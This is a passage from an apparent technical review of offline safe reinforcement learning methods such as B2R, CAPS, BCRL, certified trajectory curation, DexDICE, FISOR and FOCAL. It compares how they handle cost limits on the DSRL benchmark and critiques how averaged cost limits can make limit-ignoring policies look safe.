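B2R is safe on 35 of the 38 DSRL tasks, against 21 for CDT. It fails on AntCircle and the two Safety-Gymnasium CarCircle tasks, with costs from 1.36 to 2.14. Its return is lower than CDT's on Safety-Gymnasium (0.42 against 0.54) and Bullet-Safety-Gym (0.62 against 0.68), and much higher on MetaDrive (0.72 against 0.42). B2R uses κ to decide which trajectories to discard, which ties the model to one limit. Its main results therefore use a separate model for each limit, whereas a single CDT model can handle different limits.

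An alternative is to keep CDT and set its target cost below the limit κ. Su and colleagues tried this on four tasks, with targets of 70%, 80%, 90% and 100% of κ. On CarCircle, the normalized cost rose with the target, at 0.61, 0.70, 0.76 and 0.90. On medium roads with mean traffic in MetaDrive, it was 1.85, 1.97, 1.86 and 1.92, so lowering the target by 30% made almost no difference. B2R's normalized cost on that task was 0.63.

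The driving result is less secure than it looks. Su and colleagues' main table gives CDT a cost of 0.75 on the same task, a figure taken from the benchmark paper, and at that cost CDT would be safe without any margin. The two runs of CDT clearly differ in something other than the requested cost.

Su and colleagues also try to prove that B2R probably stays within the limit if its implicit cost predictions are accurate and its planned cost is at least δ/2 below κ. Even in its favourable case, the printed proof only bounds the total cost by κ + δ/2, which is over the limit, so support for B2R comes from its scores.

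### Switching between policies

CAPS, from Chemingui and colleagues, adapts to a cost limit κ by choosing among several policies that share a network body. It trains one policy to maximize return, another to minimize cost, and usually a few in between. It also trains a return critic and a cost critic. At each step, every policy proposes an action. CAPS discards the proposals for which the cost so far plus the predicted future cost exceeds κ, and takes the remaining one with the highest predicted return. If none remains, it takes the proposal with the lowest predicted cost.

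Suppose κ is 20, the cost so far is 12, and three policies make these proposals.

| Policy | Predicted future cost | Total | Predicted return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 15 | 27 | 90 |
| Middling | 7 | 19 | 70 |
| Cautious | 3 | 15 | 40 |

CAPS takes the middle action. If the cost so far were 18, all three totals would exceed 20 and CAPS would take the cautious action. Changing κ changes only the comparison, so CAPS needs no retraining.

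CAPS predicts future cost as if the cautious policy took over after the current action. It can therefore choose a risky action at one step after another until the allowance runs low. Chemingui and colleagues prove a safety guarantee for the case where the cost critic is exact. A critic learned offline is not exact, and one that underestimates cost will let unsafe proposals through. CAPS also uses the exact cost so far, so it should have the same problem as the car joining the motorway.

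Chemingui and colleagues report that the better of two versions was safe on 34 of the 38 tasks and had the highest return on 18 of those. A version with only the fastest and the most cautious policy was competitive with versions with more policies.

### A cost critic that knows the budget

In *Constraint-Conditioned Actor-Critic for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Guo, Zhou and colleagues (2025) feed the remaining budget to the policy and both critics. Their method, CCAC, starts each logged trajectory with a budget equal to its total cost and subtracts costs along the way, much as CDT does.

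CCAC then treats an action as out-of-distribution if taking it would lead to a cost above the budget. Overtaking may therefore be in-distribution with a budget of 40 and out-of-distribution with a budget of 5. A generator network and a classifier, both trained on the log, produce examples of out-of-distribution actions, and the cost critic learns to overestimate their cost. CPQ also raises its cost estimates for out-of-distribution actions, but its definition of out-of-distribution doesn't depend on the budget.

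Guo, Zhou and colleagues report that CCAC adapts to cost limits absent from training and to limits that change over time. They tested it on the Run, Circle and Velocity tasks, and the results below suggest that it does much worse on other tasks.

### Budget-conditioned reachability

Brahmanage and Kumar's method, BCRL, changes how the budget evolves. It first trains a cost critic that ignores reward and estimates the lowest future cost attainable, V(s) from a state and Q(s, a) after a particular action. An action is safe for a budget δ if Q(s, a) ≤ δ. After each step, BCRL sets the new budget to

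δ′ = V(s′) + (δ − Q(s, a)) / γ

where s′ is the next state and γ is the discount factor.

In the motorway example, ignoring discounting, Q for joining is 10 and the budget is 10, so the second term is zero. The new budget is 20 if traffic is jammed and 0 if it is flowing. This covers the cost of a jam but leaves no budget for speeding when traffic flows. The car's average cost is 10, as required. With a budget of 14, the spare 4 would carry over in both cases. In a deterministic environment, the formula reduces to subtraction.

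BCRL trains the policy by assigning each logged step a random budget between Q(s, a) and the largest possible cost, then applying an ordinary offline learner with the budget as part of the state. An overtaking manoeuvre with an estimated cost of 30 becomes an example for budgets of 30 and above. BCRL uses every logged step, whereas B2R would discard a trajectory with a cost of 30 when κ is 20.

Brahmanage and Kumar prove that any policy that takes only safe actions meets the cost limit on average, as long as the limit is attainable. The proof uses the true V and Q, which the method estimates from the log. It also requires that the policy never take an unsafe action, but the trained policy has no filter to enforce this and only tends to stay within the safe set because its training examples do. Finally, the proof concerns discounted cost, while the benchmark measures the undiscounted sum.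 *C2IQL* (Liu et al., 2025) addresses this last gap by training a model to recover undiscounted costs from discounted ones.

In a small grid world where the optimum can be computed, BCRL met the cost limit at every noise level for which a solution existed. Its return was slightly below the optimum, and the gap closed as the noise fell.

### Results against CDT

The table shows average normalized return and cost. The B2R row comes from Su and colleagues, and Brahmanage and Kumar ran or collected the others.

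| Method | Safety-Gymnasium, 21 tasks | Bullet-Safety-Gym, 8 tasks | MetaDrive, 9 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| B2R | 0.42 / 0.73 | 0.62 / 0.50 | 0.72 / 0.62 |
| BCRL | 0.38 / 0.57 | 0.58 / 0.67 | 0.69 / 0.81 |
| CAPS | 0.36 / 0.76 | 0.57 / 0.86 | 0.38 / 0.54 |
| CCAC | 0.41 / 3.18 | 0.54 / 1.07 | −0.06 / 0.07 |

Like B2R, BCRL gets a lower return than CDT on the robot tasks and a much higher one on the driving tasks. Brahmanage and Kumar's main text lists 28 of the 38 tasks, and BCRL is safe on all 28, compared with 25 for CAPS, 19 for CCAC and 16 for CDT. The 28 include three of the four tasks on which every OSRL method failed. BCRL meets the cost limit only narrowly on some tasks, with a cost of 0.99 on SwimmerVelocity and 0.98 on CarRun.

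CCAC fails mostly on the Goal, Button and Push tasks and the Point robot's Circle tasks. It passes every MetaDrive task, but with a negative return, as CPQ did.

Brahmanage and Kumar used the version of BCRL for random environments on the two robot suites and the deterministic version on MetaDrive. This is odd, because MetaDrive is more random than the Bullet tasks. Subtracting costs from the budget was apparently good enough for the driving tasks, so the MetaDrive scores don't measure how much the new budget rule contributes.

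### Plotting realized against requested cost

A method's average normalized cost over three limits doesn't show whether its policy obeys each one. Suppose a policy ignores the cost limit it is given and always incurs a cost of 16. At limits of 10, 20 and 40, its normalized costs are 1.6, 0.8 and 0.4. The average is 0.93, which is below 1, so the benchmark counts the policy as safe, although it exceeds the strictest limit by 60% and doesn't take advantage of the loosest.

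Su and colleagues trained a single B2R model on data relabelled for cost limits of 10, 20 and 40. Multiplying the model's normalized cost at each limit by that limit gives the realized cost.

| Task | Limit 10 | Limit 20 | Limit 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetaDrive, easy roads, sparse traffic | 4.8 | 22.4 | 28.0 |
| BallCircle | 9.0 | 15.2 | 15.6 |
| AntVelocity | 7.3 | 10.6 | 12.8 |

The driving policy exceeds the middle limit, even though its average normalized cost is only 0.77. On BallCircle, cost rises from the first limit to the second but not from the second to the third, which is twice as high. The relabelling may explain this. A trajectory with a cost of 8 appears in the training data three times, with limits of 10, 20 and 40, so training does little to make the policy act differently under a higher limit.

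Training a separate model for each limit didn't make costs follow the limits more closely. On BallCircle, the model trained for a limit of 40 had a cost of 6.4, lower than the 8.1 of the model trained for a limit of 10.

A proper test would run one trained policy at perhaps 15 or 20 requested limits, from below the lowest cost in the dataset to above the highest. It would plot realized cost against requested limit, with a point for each seed and a diagonal line where the two are equal. Points above the line are violations. A flat row of points below it means that the policy is cautious but doesn't respond to the request. A second plot would show return over the same limits, because a policy can stay below the line by barely moving.

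CDT and B2R also take a requested return, so the tester should repeat the plot with a modest and an ambitious one. If the cost rises with the requested return, the limit isn't acting as a ceiling.

The 2023 CDT paper includes a plot much like this one. Making one takes little compute for any method that doesn't retrain for each limit, because each extra limit requires another 20 simulated episodes per seed.

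## Choosing safe trajectories first, then imitating them

CDT, B2R and BCRL all give the policy a cost allowance at every step. BC-Safe uses the limit only once, to remove costly trajectories before training, yet it passed more tasks than any other method in the OSRL comparison. This may be because choosing good trajectories and imitating them is a strong method in general, or because the DSRL datasets contain so many good trajectories that choosing them is easy. If the second explanation is correct, the result gives no reason to expect BC-Safe to work on other datasets.

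### Selecting with 200 labels

BC-Safe needs the episodic cost of every trajectory. *Certified Safety Curation* (Haroon and Fleming, 2026) instead uses two weaker signals: judgments about which of two short clips is safer, and yes-or-no labels for whether each of 200 trajectories exceeded the cost limit. Its procedure has four stages.

The first stage trains a network that gives each state a safety value V(s) and ignores the action. For two clips, the model puts the probability that the first is safer at

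1 / (1 + exp(−(S₁ − S₂)))

where S₁ and S₂ are the sums of V over the states in each clip. If a clip of careful driving sums to 4 and a clip of tailgating sums to 2, the probability is 0.88. Training adjusts V until these probabilities fit 1,000 comparisons. Haroon and Fleming computed the comparisons from the benchmark's cost function, so no person judged any clips.

The second stage scores each trajectory by the average of V over its states. The comparisons constrain only sums of V, so V can be too high at one state and too low at another and still fit all of them. V is therefore unreliable at single states, but its errors tend to cancel over hundreds of states.

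The third stage decides how many of the top-scoring trajectories to keep. It starts with the top 15% and uses the labels to test whether more than a share α of these trajectories are unsafe. If the selection passes, the procedure tests a larger one, going up to the top 70%, and stops at the first failure. It keeps the largest selection that passed.

Suppose a log has 2,000 trajectories and α is 0.25. The top 15% is 300 trajectories, which include about 30 of the 200 random labels. If 76 of the 300 were unsafe, just over a quarter, a sample of 30 would contain four or fewer unsafe trajectories about 8% of the time and five or fewer about 18% of the time. Haroon and Fleming allow an error rate δ of 0.1, so the selection passes with four unsafe labels and fails with five.

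The fourth stage is behaviour cloning on the selected trajectories. If the first test in stage three fails, the procedure reports that it has no certificate and clones a smaller, more cautious selection instead. If it has a certificate, it may drop the lower-return half of the selection before cloning.

### What the certificate covers

Haroon and Fleming prove that

Pr[the procedure issues a certificate and the unsafe share exceeds α] ≤ δ

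where the probability is over the random choice of trajectories to label. The short version is that at most 25% of the selected data is unsafe, with 90% confidence. That is slightly too generous, because the bound counts the draws that produce no certificate as successes. When Haroon and Fleming redrew the labels thousands of times for HalfCheetahVelocity, the procedure issued a certificate in 24% of draws, and 20% of those certificates were wrong. The overall error rate was under 5%, as promised, but someone holding a certificate faced a risk of one in five. On PointGoal1, the procedure certified 65% of the time and was wrong in 7% of those cases. Certificates are more trustworthy on tasks where they are easy to get.

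More labels help only if few enough of the top-scoring trajectories are unsafe. PointGoal1 needs about 360 labels for a 90% chance of a certificate. On HopperVelocity, more than a quarter of the top 15% of trajectories are unsafe, so no number of labels could produce a correct certificate.

The guarantee also covers only the training set, not the policy trained on it. On SwimmerVelocity the procedure issued no certificate, but only 14.5% of the trajectories in its fallback selection were unsafe, well below the 25% that a certificate allows. The policy trained on that selection still had an average cost of 59 against a limit of 20. BC-Safe had a cost of 37, even though its training data contained no unsafe trajectories. A policy trained by imitation makes its own mistakes, which a count of unsafe trajectories in the training data can't measure.

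A selection can also fail the test because of many slight violations and still produce a safe policy, since trajectories with costs of 26 and 200 get the same label when the limit is 25.

### Results on fifteen tasks

Haroon and Fleming tested the procedure on the five Velocity tasks with a cost limit of 20 and on ten Goal, Button and Circle tasks with a limit of 25. The average cost stayed within the limit on twelve of the fifteen tasks. The procedure certified only four of those twelve, so the other eight came from the cautious fallback. BC-Safe also stayed within the limit on twelve tasks, and both methods failed on the same three, SwimmerVelocity, PointButton2 and PointCircle2.

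The table gives raw return and cost for some of the tasks. CDT's cost target here equals the limit.

| Task | Limit | BC-All | BC-Safe | Certified curation | CDT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetahVelocity | 20 | 2596 / 106 | 2170 / 3 | 2124 / 3 | 2756 / 5 |
| CarGoal1 | 25 | 15.6 / 22.4 | 10.1 / 9.0 | 8.5 / 7.9 | 26.1 / 36.9 |
| PointGoal1 | 25 | 17.5 / 36.9 | 10.4 / 12.6 | 7.2 / 8.7 | 20.2 / 36.8 |
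| PointButton1 | 25 | 7.5 / 50.9 | 1.6 / 19.9 | −0.1 / 14.3 | 23.1 / 116.5 |
| PointCircle2 | 25 | 42.0 / 158.8 | 36.8 / 44.2 | 35.8 / 87.2 | 40.2 / 27.9 |

On PointGoal1, certified curation keeps 41% of the return of imitating the whole dataset, and BC-Safe keeps 60%. Curation is also more conservative than necessary, with a cost only about a third of the limit. On CarGoal1, imitating the whole dataset already stays within the limit, and selection nearly halves the return without improving safety by the benchmark's rule. On PointButton1, the policy is safe but makes essentially no progress on the task.

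The loss of return is hard to avoid with a score that tracks only safety, because trajectories with good safety scores tend to have low returns when risky behaviour brings more return. Dropping the lower-return half of the certified selection didn't help on PointGoal1, where the return was 7.2 with this step and 7.5 without it.

Haroon and Fleming also tried cruder ways of choosing trajectories.

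| What the policy copies | Labels used | Tasks within the limit, of 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Random trajectories | None | 1 |
| Highest-return trajectories | None | 0 |
| Lowest-return trajectories | None | 8 |
| Trajectories chosen by a classifier | 200 trajectories | 11 |
| Certified curation | 1,000 clip comparisons, 200 trajectories | 12 |
| BC-Safe | Every trajectory | 12 |
| Safe clips from any trajectory | Every clip | 2 |

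A classifier trained only on the 200 labels did almost as well as the full procedure. The comparisons mainly allow the labels to be used for checking the selection instead of making it. Even imitating the lowest-return trajectories was safe on eight tasks, although it failed badly on four of the five Velocity tasks. Distinguishing safe from unsafe trajectories in DSRL evidently takes little information.

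### Whole trajectories or single steps

Choosing safe clips (the last row of the table) uses more detailed labels than BC-Safe but passes only two tasks. Haroon and Fleming argue that avoiding a hazard takes many steps in a row, and that cutting trajectories into clips breaks up the manoeuvre. The filter probably also removes too little, because most clips of a reckless trajectory contain no violation, including the one in which the robot heads straight for the hazard. On PointGoal1, the policy that imitated safe clips had a cost of 38.8, slightly worse than imitating everything.

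They prove the same point with a corridor example. At each of T steps, an agent takes a safe or a risky action, and the cost limit is zero. The state records only the step number. In the log, 20% of trajectories come from an expert who is always safe, and in the rest the agent acts safely with probability 0.7 at each step, so 76% of the actions at every step are safe. A policy that copies the whole log therefore takes ten safe actions in a row only 6% of the time, although at least 20% of the logged trajectories contain only safe actions over ten steps. Copying only the zero-cost trajectories gives a policy that is always safe.

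Weighting safe steps more heavily helps, but the weight has to grow with the length of the corridor. For a 90% chance of getting through 1,000 steps without a violation, safe actions need about 3,000 times the weight of risky ones. Haroon and Fleming capped weights at 20 in most of their experiments.

Real tasks are easier than the corridor because a state, such as a position near a hazard, gives some information about earlier choices. On PointGoal1, one of the step-weighting variants had a cost of 16.4, which is within the limit, and a return of 10.8, compared with 7.5 from copying the selected trajectories. The variant did not work on CarGoal2 or PointGoal2.

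### Learning from the rejected trajectories

BC-Safe and certified curation discard every trajectory they don't select. TraC, introduced in *Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Trajectory Classification* (Gong, Kumar and Varakantham, 2025), uses some of the remaining trajectories as examples of what not to do. It ranks the trajectories within the cost limit by return and labels the top part desirable. It labels the bottom part undesirable, along with all trajectories over the limit. The user chooses where the top part ends and the bottom part begins.

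TraC then trains the policy π as if it were a classifier. The score of a trajectory is

ψ(τ) = Σ γᵗ α log(π(aₜ | sₜ) / π₀(aₜ | sₜ))

where π₀ is a policy that copies the whole dataset, γ is the discount factor and α is now a scaling constant. The probability that a trajectory is desirable is 1 / (1 + exp(−ψ)). Suppose a trajectory has two steps, π makes each logged action twice as likely as π₀ does, and γ and α are both 1. The policy makes the trajectory four times as likely, and its probability of being desirable is 4/5. Training raises this probability for desirable trajectories and lowers it for undesirable ones, giving more weight to safe trajectories with very high or very low returns.

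Gong and colleagues point out that it is unstable to use the simpler approach of copying the good trajectories and subtracting the same copying objective for the bad ones. Because log π has no lower bound, the policy can keep improving its objective by making one bad action ever less likely. In TraC, this incentive fades once the classifier is confident.

### DexDICE

Some logs have no costs or rewards, but an expert can still point to a few careful runs and a few fast ones. In *DexDICE*, Seo, Shyn and colleagues (2026) built such a problem from DSRL. For each task they set one cost limit of 20, 40 or 80. They drew ten trajectories at random from those under the limit, and ten from those whose return exceeded that of 90% of the safe trajectories, whatever their cost. The learner gets these twenty trajectories and the full dataset without labels.

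DexDICE trains one classifier to tell the steps of the safe trajectories from steps in the full dataset. It counts a step as safe if it scores at least as high as the lowest 1% of steps in the ten safe trajectories. A second classifier estimates r(s, a), which says how much more common a step is in the fast trajectories than in the dataset as a whole. DexDICE then gives each logged step the weight

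w = exp(log r(s, a) + λ I(s, a) + γ ν(s′) − ν(s) − 1)

where I is 1 for steps that count as safe and 0 for the others, and ν is a learned function of the state that keeps the weights consistent over time, as in COptiDICE. With λ = 3, a safe-looking step gets about 20 times the weight of an otherwise identical one. The policy copies the weighted steps.

| Method | Safety-Gymnasium, 21 tasks | Bullet-Safety-Gym, 8 tasks | MetaDrive, 9 tasks | Tasks within the limit, of 38 |
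|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying the fast trajectories | 0.46 / 1.99 | 0.57 / 1.47 | 0.76 / 1.68 | 5 |
| Copying only the steps that look safe | 0.13 / 1.44 | 0.44 / 0.98 | 0.25 / 0.50 | 19 |
| Staying close to the safe trajectories | 0.27 / 0.68 | 0.46 / 1.02 | 0.33 / 0.28 | 32 |
| DexDICE | 0.37 / 0.71 | 0.59 / 0.63 | 0.50 / 0.69 | 31 |

The third row shows an existing method, DemoDICE, adapted to match how often the safe trajectories visit each state and action. It stays within the limit on one more task than DexDICE but gets a lower return in every group, because it also copies how slow the safe trajectories are, while DexDICE uses them only to decide which steps are allowed.

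When Seo and colleagues gave TraC the true rewards and costs, it stayed within the limit on 30 of the 38 tasks. FISOR, with the same information, did so on 34. OSRL's results are averaged over three limits per task, so these counts aren't directly comparable with them.

DexDICE chooses single steps and mostly succeeds. This is consistent with the corridor argument, which applies only to step weights with a fixed cap. DexDICE's λ has no cap, so in the corridor DexDICE could in principle learn to give risky steps no weight. The plain step filter in the second row passes only 19 tasks, so the fast trajectories and the consistency term seem to matter as well.

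DexDICE also includes a proof that, with high probability, an ideal policy confined to the steps that count as safe never enters the unsafe region. The proof does not cover the trained policy, which draws its actions from a normal distribution and so gives every action some probability. The proof also assumes that every step in the safe trajectories is harmless, but the experiment accepts a trajectory as safe if its total cost is below the limit.

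### Training CDT on the selected data

Because selection happens before training, any learner can train on the selected trajectories. Trained on the full data, CDT exceeded the cost limit of 25 on all eight Goal and Button tasks, even when Haroon and Fleming lowered its cost target to 5. On CarGoal1, its cost was 37.8 with a target of 25 and 40.9 with a target of 5. When they trained CDT on the selections from the four tasks with certificates, it was safe in all 36 runs.

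This improvement is smaller than it sounds. Only two of the eight Goal and Button tasks, CarGoal1 and PointGoal1, had certificates, and CDT was already safe on the other two certified tasks. Selection also cut CDT's return from 26.1 to 7.5 on CarGoal1 and from 20.2 to 5.2 on PointGoal1. Plain copying of the certified selections returned more, 8.5 and 7.5, so selection made CDT safe but removed any advantage it had over copying.

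With a looser α of 0.4, some unsafe trajectories remain in the selected data. Copying stayed within the limit on 22 of 24 selections, while CDT did so on 14. A copied policy averages over its examples, so a minority of unsafe ones has limited effect. CDT is conditioned on a high return, and the trajectories that match it are often the unsafe ones.

### Rich datasets or the right method

Figures from Seo and colleagues show that some datasets already contain safe trajectories with high returns. On PointGoal1, with a limit of 40, 1,364 of the 2,022 trajectories are safe, and the best tenth of these have a normalized return of at least 0.72. The same figure is 0.91 for HalfCheetahVelocity and 0.97 for driving on medium roads with mean traffic, but only 0.41 for BallRun, where breaking the limit yields much higher returns. Some of the best safe trajectories in the Goal tasks will be lucky, but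 luck can hardly explain the HalfCheetahVelocity figure.

BC-Safe seems to waste good data on the driving tasks, where its return is low because it copies the slow safe trajectories along with the fast ones. TraC's second ranking, by return, is an obvious improvement when the log contains fast safe trajectories, but it doesn't help when all the safe trajectories are slow.

The case for selection as a general method is strongest on the Goal and Button tasks, where CDT fails despite having the cost of every step, while a filter with 200 labels succeeds on seven of the eight tasks. The corridor argument doesn't rest on DSRL alone. Seo and colleagues also tested DexDICE on a real mobile robot, using 114 runs that one operator drove with a joystick. DexDICE reached the goal in all ten trials without coming too close to an obstacle, in an average of 16.9 seconds, while BC-Safe reached it in eight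 trials and took 36 seconds. Ten trials is a small test, and the operator deliberately drove some runs aggressively and others conservatively, so this log has the same convenient spread as DSRL.

Selection isn't the best method even across DSRL. In Haroon and Fleming's results on PointCircle2, CDT with a target of 5 had a cost of 10.2 and a return of 40.2, higher than BC-Safe's 36.8. This contradicts their claim that every method fails on PointCircle2 because the data contain no usable safe subset.

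The gap is wider on five Bullet-Safety-Gym tasks, tested with a limit of 10. Certified curation and CDT with a target of 2 were both safe on all five, but CDT had much higher return, with 598 against 307 on BallCircle and 377 against 152 on CarCircle. On DroneRun, curation's return fell to 42, while CDT's was 399. Someone without a simulator might not have known to set the target at 2, but the data supported safe policies with much higher return than imitating selected trajectories achieved.

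The evidence therefore suggests that selection scores so well on DSRL mainly because the data is rich. When a log contains many complete runs that are safe and perform well, filtering is a sensible first method, and it is much harder to get wrong than a cost critic. These results do not show that filtering would still lead without those runs.

### Data that would separate the explanations

The cleanest test of trajectory selection would remove the trajectories that already solve the task safely. On PointGoal1, that means deleting the roughly 137 trajectories with a cost below 40 and a return above 21.67, first a few at a time and then all of them. The robot would still move fast between hazards in some of the remaining trajectories and steer around them in others. A learner with access to the simulator could establish the best safe return, so that a low score could be attributed to the method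 and not to an impossible task. If selection stayed near that return as the good trajectories were removed, it would be a general method. If methods that combine parts of different trajectories overtook it, its lead on the full dataset would have depended on the trajectories that were removed.

DSRL's discarding filter can already make such datasets. The tempting versions of six Bullet tasks are close to the extreme case, and OASIS was safe on all six. Running BC-Safe and certified curation on the same data, with the same limit, would take little compute.

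Seo and colleagues tested a milder version by varying the share of safe runs among the fast demonstrations from 95% down to 5% on six tasks. DexDICE performed well until the share reached 5%. However, the unlabelled log always included complete runs of the desired behaviour, from a policy that was both safe and fast.

A second test would use a log like the cautious warehouse operator's, in which every trajectory is under the limit and BC-Safe becomes BC-All.

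## How the choice of cost limit changes the verdict

BC-Safe keeps a trajectory with a cost of 15 when the limit is 20 and discards it when the limit is 10. The benchmark also compares a trained policy's cost with the limit, so the same policy can count as safe in one paper and unsafe in another that uses a lower limit. Researchers testing on DSRL have used limits from 5 to 80.

### Three limits in one score

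Liu and colleagues average each method's scores over three limits (10, 20 and 40, or 20, 40 and 80 on Safety-Gymnasium) because a test at one limit can't show how well a method adapts to different safety requirements. The data contain few safe trajectories and many tempting risky ones at a low limit, and many safe trajectories and few tempting risky ones at a high limit. They use only three limits because covering the whole range would mean training thousands of policies.

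The average is a poor measure of adaptation, though, since a policy that ignores the limit can still pass, like the one described earlier that always costs 16. On the suites with the lower limits, such a policy passes if its fixed cost is at most

3 / (1/10 + 1/20 + 1/40) = 17.1

or 34.3 on Safety-Gymnasium. For such a policy, the three limits amount to a single limit a little below the middle one.

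A policy that does adjust to the cost limit can also pass on average while exceeding one of the limits. Costs of 2, 20 and 70 at limits of 10, 20 and 40 give an average normalized cost of 0.98, which passes because it is below 1, but the last cost is 75% over its limit. Reporting the three normalized costs separately would reveal both problems.

### What a limit allows

If each unsafe step adds a cost of 1, the limit is the average number of unsafe steps allowed per episode. The table shows what the loosest limit means for a few tasks.

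| Task | Steps per episode, at most | Loosest limit | Share of the episode | Highest cost in the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BallRun | 100 | 40 | 40% | 80 |
| CarRun | 200 | 40 | 20% | 40 |
| CarCircle | 300 | 40 | 13% | 100 |
| AntCircle | 500 | 40 | 8% | 200 |
| PointGoal1 | 1,000 | 80 | 8% | 100 |
| Driving on medium roads | 1,000 | 40 | 4% | 50 |

The same limit therefore allows five times as much cost per step on BallRun as on AntCircle. On CarRun it excludes nothing, because no recorded trajectory has a cost above 40, so BC-Safe trains on the same data as BC-All. On CarCircle, a car can be out of bounds for 40 of its 300 steps, which would make little sense if crossing the boundary were catastrophic.

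The driving tasks combine crashes and speeding into one total cost. If a crash adds 1, a car that crashes once on every trip and has no other violations has a normalized cost of 0.1 at the tightest of the three limits.

### Aiming for no violations

Zheng, Li and colleagues (2024) argue against positive cost limits in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning with Feasibility-Guided Diffusion Model*. They say that any limit above zero leaves some chance of a violation, which safety-critical industries can't accept. They add that choosing a good limit takes engineering judgement and that the best one may differ between tasks. Their method, FISOR, aims for a hard constraint, meaning no violation in any state.

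Setting κ to zero in an ordinary method doesn't work well. The true future cost of a perfectly safe policy is 0, and cost can't be negative, so the smallest overestimate makes the policy look unsafe. FISOR therefore replaces the sum of costs with a maximum. It uses a function h(s) that is negative in safe states and positive in unsafe ones, and defines the hazard of a state as

V(s) = the lowest value, over all policies, of the highest h reached from s onwards

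A state s is feasible if V(s) is at most 0, which means at least one policy can stay safe from s for the rest of the episode. If V(s) is positive, every policy will eventually break the rule. The idea comes from reachability analysis in control theory. Because h takes values on both sides of zero, a small estimation error for a clearly safe state does no harm.

FISOR estimates the hazard from the log. It trains a hazard critic Q(s, a), whose target for each logged step is

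(1 − γ) h(s) + γ max(h(s), V(s′))

where s′ is the next state and γ is close to 1. Suppose h is −1 in safe states and 25 in unsafe ones, and a car is heading for a wall too fast to stop. If the crash has a hazard of 25 and γ is 0.99, the state one step earlier has a hazard of 24.7, and the state before that 24.5. The warning spreads back to the last point where braking would still have worked.

V(s) should be the hazard of the safest available action, but searching over all actions would bring back the extrapolation errors of other critics. FISOR instead uses an asymmetric loss that pulls V(s) towards the least hazardous logged actions, so V(s) only approximates their minimum hazard. Suppose two actions are equally common in some state, swerving with a hazard of −1 and driving on with a hazard of 24. If the loss weights errors towards the safer action nine times as heavily, V(s) is 0.9 ×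 (−1) + 0.1 × 24 = 1.5, and FISOR classes the state as infeasible even though swerving is safe. With a weight ratio of 99 to 1, V(s) is −0.75 and the state is feasible. The weight ratio therefore affects how many safe states FISOR classes as feasible.

The policy copies logged actions with weights that depend on the state. In a feasible state, FISOR uses only actions with a hazard of at most 0 and gives more weight to those with high estimated return. In an infeasible state, a violation is unavoidable, so FISOR ignores return and gives the most weight to the least hazardous actions. A diffusion model learns the weighted actions. FISOR has no multiplier λ, and its two critics don't depend on the policy, so errors in the policy can't affect them.

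Zheng and colleagues report that FISOR was the only method to meet the safety requirement on every DSRL task they tested, and that it had the highest return on most. They describe this as a guarantee, but the test compares average cost with a small positive limit, and in later runs FISOR's average cost was above zero, though within that limit.

### Tests at limits of 5 and 10

Two later papers adopted tight limits and compared their own methods with FISOR. Both average their results over 60 episodes per task, a third as many as DSRL uses.

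| | DSRL | O3SRL | FOCAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on Safety-Gymnasium | 20, 40, 80 | 10 | 10 |
| Limits on Bullet-Safety-Gym | 10, 20, 40 | 5 | 5 |
| Limits on MetaDrive | 10, 20, 40 | Not tested | 5 |
| Tasks | 38 | 15 | 26 |
| Seeds | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Episodes per seed and limit | 20 | 20 | 20 |

FOCAL's limits are FISOR's. Papers described earlier chose other single limits, such as 20 for OASIS and 20 or 25 for certified curation.

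O3SRL comes from the group behind CAPS. Chemingui, Deshwal and colleagues (2025), in *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, fold the limit into the reward and then run an ordinary offline learner. The new reward is

r − λ (c − (1 − γ) κ)

With γ = 0.99 and κ = 5, the allowance per step is 0.05. At λ = 5, an unsafe step with a cost of 1 loses 4.75 and a safe step gains 0.25. Since O3SRL rescales rewards to at most 0.9, the loss from one unsafe step exceeds the maximum reward from five steps.

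Every ten training updates, the method picks λ again from five values between 0 and 5. It tends to pick the value that makes the current policy look worst. This is a high λ if the policy exceeds the cost limit, so that training penalizes cost, and 0 if the policy is well within the limit, so that training focuses on return. The method therefore doesn't have to estimate the policy's cost separately, which the researchers consider too unstable to do every round.

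O3SRL was safe on all eight Bullet tasks at a cost limit of 5 and on six of seven Safety-Gymnasium tasks at a limit of 10. FISOR was safe on six of the same Bullet tasks and four of the same Safety-Gymnasium tasks. Although FISOR aims for no violations, its normalized cost on PointCircle2 was 18.02, or about 180 unsafe steps in an episode of 500.

O3SRL's perfect score on the Bullet tasks is fragile on DroneRun, where its normalized cost averaged 0.68 with a standard deviation of 1.18 over three seeds. Costs can't be negative, so this average and spread are possible only if two policies had costs near 0 and the third had a cost near 2, which is twice the limit. Six seeds gave a similar average of 0.74. O3SRL failed on DroneRun when Chemingui and colleagues updated λ every step or every hundred steps, and also when they spaced the five values of λ evenly.

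The spacing of the penalties also explains most of O3SRL's response to the cost limit. With evenly spaced penalties, its DroneCircle policies had a return of about 0.46 and no cost at limits of 5, 20 and 40. The researchers then wrote a rule by hand that sets the penalties closer to zero, and closer still as the limit rises. With this rule, return rose from 0.49 at the tightest limit to 0.65 at the loosest, where the policies incurred 85% of the allowed cost.

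FOCAL, introduced in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (Keswani, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), keeps FISOR's hazard critic but drops its slow diffusion model. Keswani, Kumar and colleagues also object to the exponentially weighted copying that FISOR and LSPC use, because it magnifies errors in the critic's estimates. FOCAL instead trains a generator network to produce actions close to the logged ones, shifted slightly towards higher return in feasible states or lower hazard in infeasible ones. At deployment, it generates several candidate actions, discards those with a positive hazard and takes the one with the highest estimated return. FOCAL took 1.43 seconds to run a thousand steps of the Walker2d task, against about 18 for FISOR.

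| Suite | FISOR, return / cost | FOCAL, return / cost |
|---|---|---|
| Safety-Gymnasium, 9 tasks | 0.33 / 0.39 | 0.47 / 0.39 |
| Bullet-Safety-Gym, 8 tasks | 0.39 / 0.10 | 0.54 / 0.17 |
| MetaDrive, 9 tasks | 0.36 / 0.25 | 0.35 / 0.70 |

Both methods stayed within the limit on all 26 tasks. FOCAL had higher return on the robot tasks, but on the driving tasks it had nearly three times FISOR's cost for the same return. Both do worse by the stricter standard of no violations, as FISOR's average cost rounds to 0.00 on only seven tasks and FOCAL's on ten. On CarGoal1, FISOR averaged about eight unsafe steps per episode and passed because the limit was 10. Keswani and colleagues state that FOCAL does not guarantee safety in individual states, since its critic classes some unsafe actions as safe.

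### The same policies under two protocols

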